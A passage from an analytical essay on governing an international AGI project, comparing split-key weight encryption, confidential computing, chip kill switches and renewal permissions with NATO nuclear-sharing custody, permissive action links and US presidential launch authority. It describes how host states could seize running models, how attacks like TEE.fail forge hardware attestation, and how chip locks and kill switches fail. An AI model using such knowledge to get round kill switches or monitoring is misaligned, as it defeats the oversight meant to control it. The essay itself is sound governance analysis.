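The United States reaches two-thirds if the total is 78 points or less. The total would be that low if companies bought nearly all of the 23 points and those points did not count. It might also be that low on the project's first day, before anyone had bought them. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then decide alone when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to amend the treaty. If all 100 points counted, it would need almost 15 more, which is nearly everything the other eight founders have. The founders' test would remove most of this uncertainty, because the United States would need five other founders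 to agree under any count of the equity.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation the plan is named after, had a sturdier rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely, but the United States still needed an ally. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

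Intelsat's members also agreed to renegotiate, and in 1973 they capped the American share at 40%. MacAskill copies this by making his treaty an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The negotiation could take place after the project had built AGI. If the United States controlled most of the project by then, it would have much less reason to give up votes than it had with telephone satellites.

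### Where the model runs

The main weakness of a split key is that it protects a model only in storage. The weights must be decrypted during use, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities*. A state could therefore send soldiers into a data centre where the model was running and take it over without asking anyone for a key share.

A member state outside the United States could host a large system. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding states. If the project had ten million H100s and the other eight founders split their half evenly, each would host 625,000 chips, with enough memory for 25,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights. The draft treaty would also allow one founder to host the entire non-American half.

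Confidential computing is the most developed defence against a host. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how it works on recent Nvidia chips. The hardware creates a sealed area and encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. It then signs a measurement of the software inside, so a remote user can check what is running before trusting it. The weights stay protected in the chips' memory and on the connections between chips. A project could combine this with secret sharing by having each founder send its part of the key only to a machine that had passed the check. The data centre's owner would then have the chips and the electricity but could not read the model.

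Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank priorities in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights, which engineers have yet to develop, came eighth. Gekker and colleagues warn of a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems, and note that most current efforts cover running a model rather than training it. An AGI project would need protection during both training and use.

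A host state is also a much more dangerous opponent than designers usually plan for. *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses these protections to prove facts about a model, is typical in excluding physical attacks on the hardware. The Hacker News (October 2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail that used a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the keys that sign the software check. Somebody with a signing key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, which defeats Nvidia's safeguards too. SecurityWeek explains that the attack requires physical access, which a government that has seized a data centre would have.

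Another problem is that the signatures depend on the manufacturer, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If the US government forced one of them to certify a machine falsely, the other founders might send their parts of the key to a machine that the United States could read. Even if the hardware were flawless, the host could still take over the operators' accounts and give instructions to the running model without seeing the weights.

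The project might be able to run the model without ever decrypting it. In *SecureRouter* (2026), two parties each hold a random-looking number for every secret value, and the two numbers add up to the real one. The parties can add secret values without communicating, but to multiply them they must exchange messages. If a model had 100 layers and each layer needed just one exchange between continents, lasting a tenth of a second, every token would take at least ten seconds. That might be tolerable for a few important questions, but not for thousands of AI agents.

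*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a faster approach. Each participant trains and runs only one part of the model, and the parts keep changing in a coordinated way, so pieces collected at different times don't fit together. This works if attackers have far less computing power than the model needs. In Intelsat for AGI, the United States would have half of the total computing power, so that member alone could fail to meet this condition.

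A simpler precaution is to keep the weights in very few places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this, and warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to achieve. But running the model only in the United States, for example, would leave one place to guard at the risk of letting one government seize everything, which spreading data centres among the founders is meant to prevent.

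### Kill switches

The founders would respond to a seizure by using the kill switches for the data centres, but MacAskill leaves it unclear whether each founder could use them alone. If all nine could, and each had a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 37%. That is the same as the chance of at least one of nine full copies going astray, though a shutdown is easier to undo. If all nine had to agree, the switches would be useless against the United States, which could refuse.

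A rule requiring any four founders for a shutdown would work much better. If the founders acted independently, wrongful shutdowns would fall to 0.06%. If the United States seized the project and each of the other eight founders had a 70% chance of responding, there would be a 94% chance that at least four responded.

A shutdown switch also has to work after the host has taken control of the building. If it works by sending a signal, the host's soldiers can cut the cable. A safer design makes chips stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. If a chip needs permission from k of n states, any n − k + 1 of them can stop it by refusing. Requiring permission from six of nine states, for example, would let any four shut it down.

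Permissions that last too long would give a host state time to use what it had seized. Aarne and Petrie mention three months as a possible lifetime for the approved rules on a chip. A state that seized a data centre at a random moment would then have about 45 days left on average. Daily renewal would cut this to 12 hours, but a short quarrel or a network failure could then stop the whole project. A state that had secretly found a way round the locks on its own chips could also blackmail the others by refusing to renew their permissions, since it would then have the only working system. Letting a majority extend the old permissions would help, though a group that could do so might secretly keep some of its chips on old rules after agreeing to stricter ones.

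The chips for this don't exist in the form the project would need. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a processor that checks a chip's work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Belfield proposes that the states that control chip production require features such as multiparty control. Two rival blocs could each build a checking processor, with the chip locking if the two gave different results, so that nobody would have to rely on a single manufacturer.

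Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the new parts to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker. Installing new low-level software might be quicker still, but an attacker could sometimes get past it by disturbing a chip's voltage at the right moment.

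The locks would also protect less well against theft than against forbidden training. A state would have to defeat the locks on a great many chips to train a forbidden model, but Aarne and Petrie warn that it might need to defeat only one to steal a finished model. A kill switch has no effect on weights that have already been taken out of the data centre.

MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject switches that let its allies turn off American data centres. He mentions a milder variant from his colleague Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. No founder could then halt the project alone, and a state that destroyed its chips by mistake would lose only those. But if the United States owned half of the ten million chips, the other eight founders could destroy all of theirs and it would still have five million. They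 might not manage to destroy all of theirs if some were in American buildings, because the United States could disconnect those chips before their owners acted.

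## NATO nuclear sharing and seizure by a host state

The United States has faced the risk of a host state seizing its nuclear weapons since September 1954, when it first placed them in Europe. Under nuclear sharing, allied governments provide bases for American bombs, and some also provide the aircraft and pilots that would drop them in a war. The United States keeps the bombs and the codes that unlock them, which NATO (2026) describes as "absolute control and custody". A host state could therefore physically reach the weapons on its soil but is not supposed to be able to use them. A founding country that hosted one of the data centres in MacAskill's project would be in much the same position, although no government has yet seized a data centre to get hold of an advanced AI model.

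### The hosts and their powers

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 100 to 120 American nuclear bombs were in Europe in January 2026. All are B61-12s, a recent model with a guided tail, and are kept at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly the United Kingdom. Clapp, in *Nuclear deterrence in Europe and the French 'forward deterrence' initiative*, a 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, lists six bases in the first five countries and mentions media reports that American weapons returned to Lakenheath in Britain in July 2025. Britain plans to buy twelve F-35A aircraft and take part in the bombing role from the early 2030s. Turkish aircraft have only a reserve role.

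To use one of these bombs, NATO would need approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, to which every member except France belongs, and authorisation from the American president, so a host government cannot use one alone. It could presumably refuse to let its own pilots fly, but the United States has other bombs and aircraft. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Italian government once wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory.

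### How American custody became "symbolic"

At first, even the American armed forces did not hold their own bombs. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took charge of them at the end of 1946, and generals complained that they needed instant access to the bombs and practice in handling them. The military did not gain full custody of the weapons at its storage sites until 1959, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

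The same wish for readiness weakened American custody of nuclear weapons abroad. Some early missiles in Europe needed two keys to launch, one held by an American and one by an officer of the allied unit. According to the history, American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

Members of Congress inspected NATO bases in November and December 1960. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, later told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that there had been "actually very little real custody on our part". He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. One base depended on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

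Custody was still weak in April 1962, when officials from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission visited ten allied sites. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), by a State Department observer who accompanied them, warned that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons already fitted to aircraft and missiles. The United States had no effective plan to stop them.

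The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey were the clearest case. They stood upright in groups of three with their warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. The host's soldiers controlled the gate and guarded the missiles. A six-man American team served four-day shifts, and one of its officers wore the keys needed to fuel and fire the missiles. But the Americans could not reach the warheads unless the host's crew lowered the missiles. Flying all the warheads out would take 45 hours, assuming there were enough cargo planes. The observer concluded that American custody was "essentially symbolic".

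An American on the spot could still have stopped a launch by shooting holes in the missile or throwing a grenade into the launch van, but the host would have kept the warheads. Similarly, a kill switch can shut down an AI system, but it doesn't recover copied weights from whoever has them.

### Permissive action links

Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested fitting the weapons with an electronic lock that Americans would control. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for such locks were under way. In April 1962 Kennedy let deliveries for allied forces resume and ordered urgent work on the locks. On 6 June he extended the order to every nuclear weapon under NATO commands in Europe, including those for American forces. The aims included preventing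 "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

The lock is called a permissive action link (PAL). The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes a memo in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explains the first versions. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Some other weapons would get a combination lock over the socket where the crew had to insert a plug to arm the weapon. Wiesner expected the full programme to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

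Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, from easiest to hardest: stopping a psychotic individual, meeting the legal and political requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought the locks could not fully achieve the last aim unless the weapon also destroyed itself when tampered with. So the government knew from the beginning that the locks offered only partial protection against a host state.

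### Always and never

Military planners want a nuclear weapon to work whenever the president orders its use and never otherwise. A lock makes unauthorised use less likely but adds another way for an authorised order to fail. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that a hastily introduced locking device could in effect disarm American troops. In a nuclear war, an explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the code, or the radio link might fail. The committee shared his concern. It wanted locks on weapons that an ally might seize but saw no need for them on American ships.

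Wiesner answered that commanders could keep the code at any level they liked, even with the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the old readiness. But that would also remove much of the protection, and commanders would be most tempted to do it in a crisis, when an ally might also be most tempted to seize the weapon.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that in a war there is a 20% chance that any given command post loses contact with the troops and a 1% chance that an unauthorized person gets its code. Suppose also that the posts fail independently of one another.

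| Who can unlock the weapon | Troops cannot unlock it when ordered | Someone unauthorised can unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| One post | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of five posts | 0.03% | 5% |
| Any two of five posts together | 0.7% | 0.1% |

More copies of the code make the weapon more reliable but less secure. Splitting the code so that any two posts can reconstruct it but no single post can, as the founders of an AGI project might split an encryption key, is both more reliable and more secure than keeping it at a single headquarters. The gain in reliability would be smaller in practice, because a nuclear attack would probably cut off several posts at once.

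### Greece and Turkey in 1974

Turkish pilots at four bases kept a round-the-clock "nuclear watch" during the Cold War, ready to take off with American weapons, according to Worldcrunch. Greece also hosted American nuclear weapons. The two allies came close to war in July 1974. The military junta in Athens organised a coup on Cyprus on 15 July, and Turkey invaded the island five days later.

The OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, reports that when Turkish troops landed in Cyprus, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered an operation involving aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. Censors have blacked out what the operation was, but the remaining text refers to taking something "from" the missiles, and the Nike Hercules, a surface-to-air missile of the time, could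 carry a nuclear warhead. Schlesinger was almost certainly having nuclear weapons removed from the aircraft and missiles.

The locks had been in place for ten years if Wiesner's schedule had held, but Schlesinger did not want to rely on them. He had reason to be cautious. Officers had seized power in Greece twice since Holifield's warning, in 1967 and 1973, and Washington received reports that the Turks were not cooperating fully. That week Greece also seized an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo, which apparently included no nuclear weapons.

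### Incirlik in 2016

About 50 B61 bombs were at Incirlik air base in southern Turkey in July 2016, when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. The base was an operational centre of the coup attempt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up*. The government arrested the base's Turkish commander and several other officers, and cut off its electricity for nearly a week. The 3,000 American personnel had to stay on the base and ration water.

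The bombs lay in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, behind double fences. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that about 130 American guards protected them full time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, written soon after the coup attempt, says there was an "extremely low" chance that a determined group with inside help could have reached the vaults, disabled the permissive action links (PALs) and used a bomb. The bombs are nearly twelve feet long and hard to move without proper equipment, and American and NATO forces would have used any means necessary to recover one.

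Experts disagreed about how much the locks would help. Wesley Clark, a former NATO commander, said that capturing one of the bombs would be "like having a block of concrete". Robert Peurifoy, the engineer who designed the first such controls for weapons in Europe, thought they might only delay a terrorist. "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud," he warned. Both could be right if the locks would keep a bomb unusable for the first few days but could be defeated over the following months. The Congressional Research Service's estimate depends on guards and rescuers arriving before the locks fail.

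Critics also had a political objection, which would hold even if nobody could steal a bomb. In October 2019, after Turkey invaded northern Syria, American officials reviewed plans to evacuate the bombs. One said the weapons were now essentially "Erdogan's hostages", because flying them out would mark the end of the alliance in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* quotes this remark and argues that the United States had made the choice harder by waiting. The air force had apparently rehearsed an evacuation in 2017 and 2019, so the main obstacle was probably political. *Urgent* also argues that the Pentagon probably would not approve sending nuclear bombs to Incirlik if none were there already.

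This reply is persuasive, and it doesn't contradict the Congressional Research Service. A host can gain influence from weapons it will never be able to use, simply because the owner would find it embarrassing to take them back. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* now lists about 20 bombs at Incirlik and mentions unconfirmed reports that the United States removed the bombs after 2016. Clapp still includes Incirlik among the six bases.

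### New hosts and the French offer

The number of host states may grow. Flatoff (2026) reports in *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* that Poland and Lithuania confirmed talks with the United States in June about their part in NATO's nuclear deterrence. Finland's parliament lifted the country's ban on nuclear weapons the same month. Lithuania's parties agreed in July to seek the removal of a constitutional ban, which would require a two-thirds majority in two separate votes. Russia may have its own nuclear sharing arrangement with Belarus. Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko claimed in December 2024 to have dozens of Russian nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and Korda had found no conclusive public evidence of warheads there by January 2026.

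In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a different arrangement for France's allies, called "forward deterrence". Allies would consult France regularly, join its nuclear exercises and perhaps temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. France alone would decide whether to use the weapons, plan their use and define the vital interests they protect. It offers no formal guarantee to defend its allies with them.

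Hosting French aircraft would create another place where someone might try to seize a nuclear weapon, but would not give anyone else authority to use one. French crews could presumably fly home with any weapons they had brought, which would make withdrawal easier than at Incirlik. Keeping visits short would also make withdrawal less insulting to the host. An AGI project could similarly move its model between data centres on a fixed schedule, so that no host could treat a departure as a judgement on its loyalty.

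### Locking and withdrawing a model

Encrypted weights in storage are safer than a locked bomb if a host seizes them. Someone with months to spare can try to bypass the bomb's lock or cut it open for its nuclear material, but a file encrypted with a good modern method is useless without the key, however long the thief keeps it. However, a bomb can stay locked for decades, while a project would want to run its model every day, decrypted, in the host's building. A running model is more like a Jupiter missile in 1962, which stood ready to launch with its warhead attached.

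A project could usually be more cautious than NATO. Lemnitzer feared that weapons would fail in the middle of a war, but stopping a model for a day would normally mean losing only time and money. The project could accept more false alarms, and it could require chips' permission to run to be renewed often. This would become much harder once hospitals or air defences depended on the model, so the project should settle the rules before then.

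Kennedy's sequence is also worth copying. He stopped deliveries, ordered locks and then allowed deliveries to resume, though the first new weapons probably arrived before their locks did. He needed no ally's consent because the United States owned the weapons. An AGI project that had already sent weights to nine states would find this sequence much harder to follow. Wiesner expected to fit locks to all the NATO weapons in about two years, while Petrie and Aarne's estimates for replacing the world's leading AI chips with lockable ones range from about four to eight years. That strengthens the case for keeping the weights in very few places until the locks work.

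Withdrawing a model is far easier than withdrawing a bomb. The project could erase the decryption keys in seconds, without having to fly anything out, and could restore the model within an hour over a fast connection. The withdrawal would be less of a public insult because the project could reverse it the same day, and this should weaken the host's hold over the project. However, erasing the keys helps only if the host has not already made a decrypted copy. The chips would also remain, and if the host had 625,000 of them, as in the earlier example, they would give it much more leverage than the weights.

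A power cut like the one at Incirlik would leave a bomb in a vault dangerous, but it could shut down a data centre. The chips alone would need more than 400 megawatts in a data centre with 625,000 H100s, which is hard to supply from emergency generators for a week. Any host that controls the electricity supply can therefore halt its own data centre, whatever the treaty says about kill switches, but it would have to restore power to use the stolen model there.

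### Guards, copies and chips

The guards at Incirlik only had to hold out until help came, and it would have come from the most powerful military in the world. Guards at a Dutch or Korean data centre might expect similar support if the United States backed the project. But MacAskill's plan would put half of the chips in the United States. If Washington seized those chips, the other founders' guards could destroy equipment or cut cables, but they could not expect to be rescued. NATO's experience is therefore a better guide to seizure by a smaller member than to seizure by the strongest one.

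The 1962 survey suggests testing any host's data centre by asking what the project's own staff could do if every local employee refused to help. Although the agreements put the Americans in control at the Jupiter sites, without local help they could wreck a missile but could not remove its warhead. If local engineers controlled a data centre's doors, network and maintenance accounts, the project's staff might not even be able to shut the model down. Outsiders should carry out this test, as Holifield's committee did, because the people running the bases had grown used to the arrangements.

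The comparison is weakest on copying. An inspector can count 50 bombs and know that nobody has taken one, but a count would not reveal that someone had copied the weights, because the originals would still be there. The nearest Cold War equivalent was the fear that somebody would secretly X-ray a warhead to learn its design. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* mentions a new effort to watch for signs of this, which was short of monitoring equipment. During the survey, Washington also ordered that aircraft on alert carry no two-stage weapons, the more advanced type, and the observer's party suspected that the fear of X-raying was the reason. But a copy of the weights would give a thief the finished model, whereas someone who X-rayed a warhead would still have to obtain nuclear material and build a bomb.

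Someone who stole the model would still need chips to run it, just as someone who stole a bomb would need a way to deliver it. Incirlik had no aircraft qualified to drop its bombs, so American or allied planes would have had to fly in and collect them. A host country with a data centre would already have the chips. A project could keep backup copies in countries with few chips, but it could not run the model there. Keeping bombs at Incirlik without aircraft to drop them similarly limited their use, and one analyst told the Los Angeles Times that they were "entirely symbolic".

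No host is known to have seized an American nuclear bomb. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. By a rough count, European countries have hosted these weapons for a combined 400 years. If the chance of a seizure were 0.75% per country each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of 400 years without one. At that rate, the chance that at least one of nine founders would seize its data centre within ten years is

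1 − (1 − 0.0075)⁹⁰ ≈ 49%

The true rate may be far lower, but NATO's record alone is not enough to establish this. The owner of a stolen bomb would also know about the theft, whereas a project could go ten years without discovering a copied model and still not know whether one existed.

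## Presidential authority to launch nuclear weapons

American nuclear bombs at NATO bases are protected by guards, vaults and coded locks, but the president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of any other American official. Only the president has this power, which officials call sole authority. Almost everyone else in the system works under some form of two-person rule, which prevents any one person from taking a critical step towards firing a weapon.

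### How the decision reached the president

According to Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, *All the King's Weapons*, sole authority began as a restraint. In July 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved an order to bomb Japan. The order listed four cities and directed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman let the plan go ahead, but the military did not need his approval for each attack. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

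On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that morning. According to a cabinet member's diary, Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Truman had always been able to halt the bombing, but after Marshall's note it could continue only if he authorized it.

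The armed forces pressed for custody of the country's atomic bombs in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. President Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no coded locks, so anyone holding one could use it. That September the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a policy paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the president. The Pentagon reaffirmed that policy in a report to Congress in November 2024. By then the main argument for the policy had changed from preventing unnecessary use to making retaliation fast.

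Truman would not share the decision with allies either. A 1943 agreement had required British consent before the United States used the bomb against anyone else, but it lapsed after the war. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for a written promise of consultation and got only a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed. In 1962 the United States told its NATO allies that it would consult them "if time permits". Since the president judges whether time permits, the promise is weakest in an emergency. Belfield's AI partnership, in which the US government would notify or consult its allies, would have the same weakness.

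### Commanders with advance permission

For much of the Cold War, people other than the president could start a nuclear war. President Eisenhower worried that an order might not reach the forces in time, so in 1956 he gave air defence units advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him or had no time to try. McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy in 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

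Another set of standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders in October 1968, and he told commanders to answer conventional attacks with conventional forces only. The last advance permission appears to have ended in 1992, although missile submarines kept some technical ability to launch without outside authorisation until 1997.

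These permissions addressed a weakness of sole authority. If only one person can act, an enemy can prevent any response by killing that person or cutting the telephone lines. Deputies, like extra copies of a bomb's code, make a response more reliable but weaken security. A director with sole power over an AI project would have the same reason to appoint deputies.

### A launch order, step by step

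A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast about half as long. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that detecting the attack and sending an order would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle describes what would happen in that time.

1. **Conference.** Satellites detect the heat of a launch almost immediately, and ground radars can pick up the missiles about ten minutes into their flight. Officers call in more and more senior people and finally the president. In a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president at once. Advisers can recommend a response, but the president need not ask for their advice or follow it.
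2. **Choice.** A military aide carries a briefcase, known as the football, with a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one, ask planners for another if there is time, or wait. Lawyers review the options in advance and would give any new plan a faster review.
3. **Authentication.** The president reads out a code from a card, known as the biscuit, to a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon. This proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons.
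4. **Transmission.** The command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. The centre could send it within a minute.
5. **Execution.** Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes. Land-based missiles could leave as little as two minutes after the order arrived, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

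The two-person rule applies to the last step. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, including the captain. On land, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast one vote for launch, and two votes are enough to launch the missiles.

No crew can therefore launch alone, and three crews can refuse without stopping the launch. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing a genuine order, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time. The arrangement is designed to ensure that crews carry out the president's orders and nobody else's, so it protects well against a rogue officer but hardly at all against a reckless president.

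### Officers who might refuse

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. In the second case, no missiles are on their way, so officers have time to ask why the president wants a strike. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a president would need many people's cooperation and that their questions would slow the process.

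General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have paused to discuss the order with the president. Officers must refuse an illegal order, including one that violates the law of armed conflict, for example by causing civilian deaths out of proportion to the military aim. Kehler could not imagine senior officers simply carrying out an illegal nuclear order, but he conceded that it was theoretically possible.

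Refusal is a weak safeguard. Officers presume that orders from their superiors are lawful, and those who disobey a lawful order can face up to five years in prison in peacetime and death in wartime. Underground launch crews would know almost nothing about why the order was given, so any serious questions would have to be raised at the command centre or Strategic Command before the message went out. Even there, the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

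War would make an order harder to challenge. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, gives the example of a strike that would kill seven million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. Such a strike could be lawful if the president could show that it would work. Weaver is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees much less protection against one who behaves erratically in a war.

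In the best-known case of resistance, in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or Henry Kissinger if President Nixon, who was close to resigning, ordered a nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle's source is an obituary of Schlesinger published 40 years later, which makes the story less certain. An Atlantic article excerpted by Magzter notes that formal control stayed with Nixon alone until he resigned. If Schlesinger did give the instruction, the officials had no duty to follow it.

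The events of 2021 are better documented. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, became worried about President Trump's behaviour after the attack on the Capitol and told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came. In a memo to Congress that September, Milley described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. He would join the conference, help to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". That could have let him argue against the order or delay it, but he did not claim a veto.

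Some stories about the president's identification card are also better supported than others. Jimmy Carter is only rumoured to have sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit, and Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw his card away with his clothes, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. A lost card would be more likely to delay a real order than to let a stranger order a launch.

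### For and against sole authority

Defenders of sole authority usually cite speed, because a second person might be dead, out of reach or unwilling to agree while missiles were in the air. A brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies reports concerns that limits on the president could delay a response and make American threats less credible to enemies and allies. Defenders also cite civilian control, since the president, unlike generals, is elected. Requiring a second civilian's agreement might not add much protection, because the obvious candidate, the Secretary of Defense, is appointed by the president.

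The president's need to decide quickly comes partly from how the United States has arranged its weapons. Land-based missiles are vulnerable, so a president may feel pressure to use them before they are destroyed. Submarines at sea would probably survive. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that a president can "ride out" an attack and retaliate later. Waiting would also leave time to discover that a warning was false. In 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency sent out a false missile alert by mistake, and the agency took 38 minutes to text a correction, longer than a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive. The military had detected nothing, but the same mistake during a crisis could have been much more dangerous.

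The need for speed doesn't explain why one person should be able to order a first strike, because no incoming attack forces a quick decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that other nuclear states have less risky chains of command. Dumbacher thinks a launch based on a miscalculation is arguably a greater danger today than a massive surprise attack, and a second opinion could help prevent such a launch. Civilian control is a reason to keep the decision away from generals, but two civilians could control the weapons as well as one.

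Presidents have been cautious on the whole. *A Sobering Duty*, Kos's 2025 CSIS study of each president's experience, found that most were horrified by the plans for nuclear war. They consulted advisers but did not always take their advice. This record is reassuring, but it can't guarantee that the next president will be cautious. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argues that the war with Iran increased the danger because Trump has many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise strike.

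Knight-Boyle reluctantly suggests that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, because every alternative has serious drawbacks. This argument is more convincing for retaliation than for a first strike, because delaying a first strike by an hour would rarely matter.

### Bills in Congress

The main reform proposals accept this distinction and leave retaliation largely alone. In January 2025 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill to restrict first use. According to congress.wiki's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), it would forbid spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The restriction would not apply if the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed to the president that a nuclear attack on the United States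 or an ally had already occurred. In a letter to President Biden published by Markey's office, the two sponsors had argued that only Congress can declare war and that no act of war is clearer than using nuclear weapons first.

Representative Scott Peters proposed a lighter check in May 2025. congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025) explains that, unless Congress had declared war, the Secretary of Defense would have to certify to congressional leaders within the seven days before a first strike that the decision was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that the certification requirement would give an unelected official nearly a veto, and that officials might disagree about whether an enemy attack had begun. The second objection is more serious, because an argument about which rule applies could use up the time the exception is meant to save.

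Neither bill had moved beyond referral to committee by late 2025, and Dumbacher thought such legislation unlikely to advance. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The Pentagon has been adding to the president's nuclear options, according to testimony by Elbridge Colby, a senior official. Klippenstein (2026) published the testimony in September in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*. In October more than 200 groups urged Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, Common Dreams reported.

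A majority vote in Congress may not be enough to restrain the president. In June 2026 both houses voted to withdraw American troops from the war with Iran, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) explains that the war continued because the resolution did not have the force of law. Either nuclear bill would have that force if enacted, but the president could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

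### Speed in an AI project

An AI project could easily require two engineers to approve every copy or deployment of a model. Such a rule can stop either engineer from acting alone and still leave one leader who can order them to act together, as with missile crews. Whether a project needs such a leader depends largely on whether the argument from speed applies to it.

That argument is good for a power to halt, because gathering a committee could take too long if a model is breaking into other companies' computers. It is much weaker for a power to proceed, because a project that waits before training or deploying a model normally loses only time.

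The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability r. Acting immediately on a genuine alarm prevents a loss L, while acting on a false one causes a harm H. On average, acting is better than waiting if

r / (1 − r) > H / L

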